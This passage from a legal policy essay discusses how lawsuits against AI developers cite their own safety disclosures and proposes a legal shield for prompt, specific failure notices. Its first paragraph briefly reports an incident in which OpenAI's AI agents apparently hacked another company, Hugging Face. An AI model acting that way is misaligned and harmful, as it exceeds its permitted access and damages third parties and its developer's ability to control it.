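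Plaintiffs are now using AI developers' disclosures against them. Bernard and Hendrix note that the October complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident in which its AI agents hacked another company, Hugging Face. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the same incident and several others that came to light as companies investigated their own models. A lawyer advising a developer might reasonably suggest publishing less next time. There seems to be no study of whether developers have done so, and the fall in transparency scores in 2025 can't show it because it came before these suits.

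A company also takes legal risks by staying silent. If it hid a known danger, it will look much worse to a jury than if it had disclosed it, and ignorance is a poor defence if the company should have known. Under the EU's new directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

### Protecting candid disclosure

US law already protects some attempts to fix a problem. In federal court, if a company adds a warning after an injury, the plaintiff generally can't use it to prove that the product was defective. Without this rule, a company might leave a bad label alone for fear of seeming to admit fault. But California's courts don't apply their version of the rule to strict liability claims, so it may not help OpenAI with those claims in San Francisco. Drug companies have a further protection: reporting an adverse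 event to the FDA does not count as admitting that the drug caused it.

Legislatures could protect AI developers that disclose failures promptly and specifically. Suppose a developer tells every API customer that version 4.2 of its transcription model invents words during long silences, explains how to test for this and sends the same notice to a public database. The notice alone would not count as an admission that the model was defective. A patient injured by this failure six months before the notice could still sue, and could use the developer's internal records to show what it knew and when.

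The protection should cover only the notice, and should not shield the developer from liability for the harm. If it covered the underlying test results, a developer could stop injured people from using its most damaging evidence in court by putting that evidence in a notice. The protection should also exclude general disclaimers, and failures that a developer discovered long before it reported them. A deadline for sending the notice, such as 30 days from confirming a failure, would help because a developer that waited to see whether anyone sued would lose the protection.
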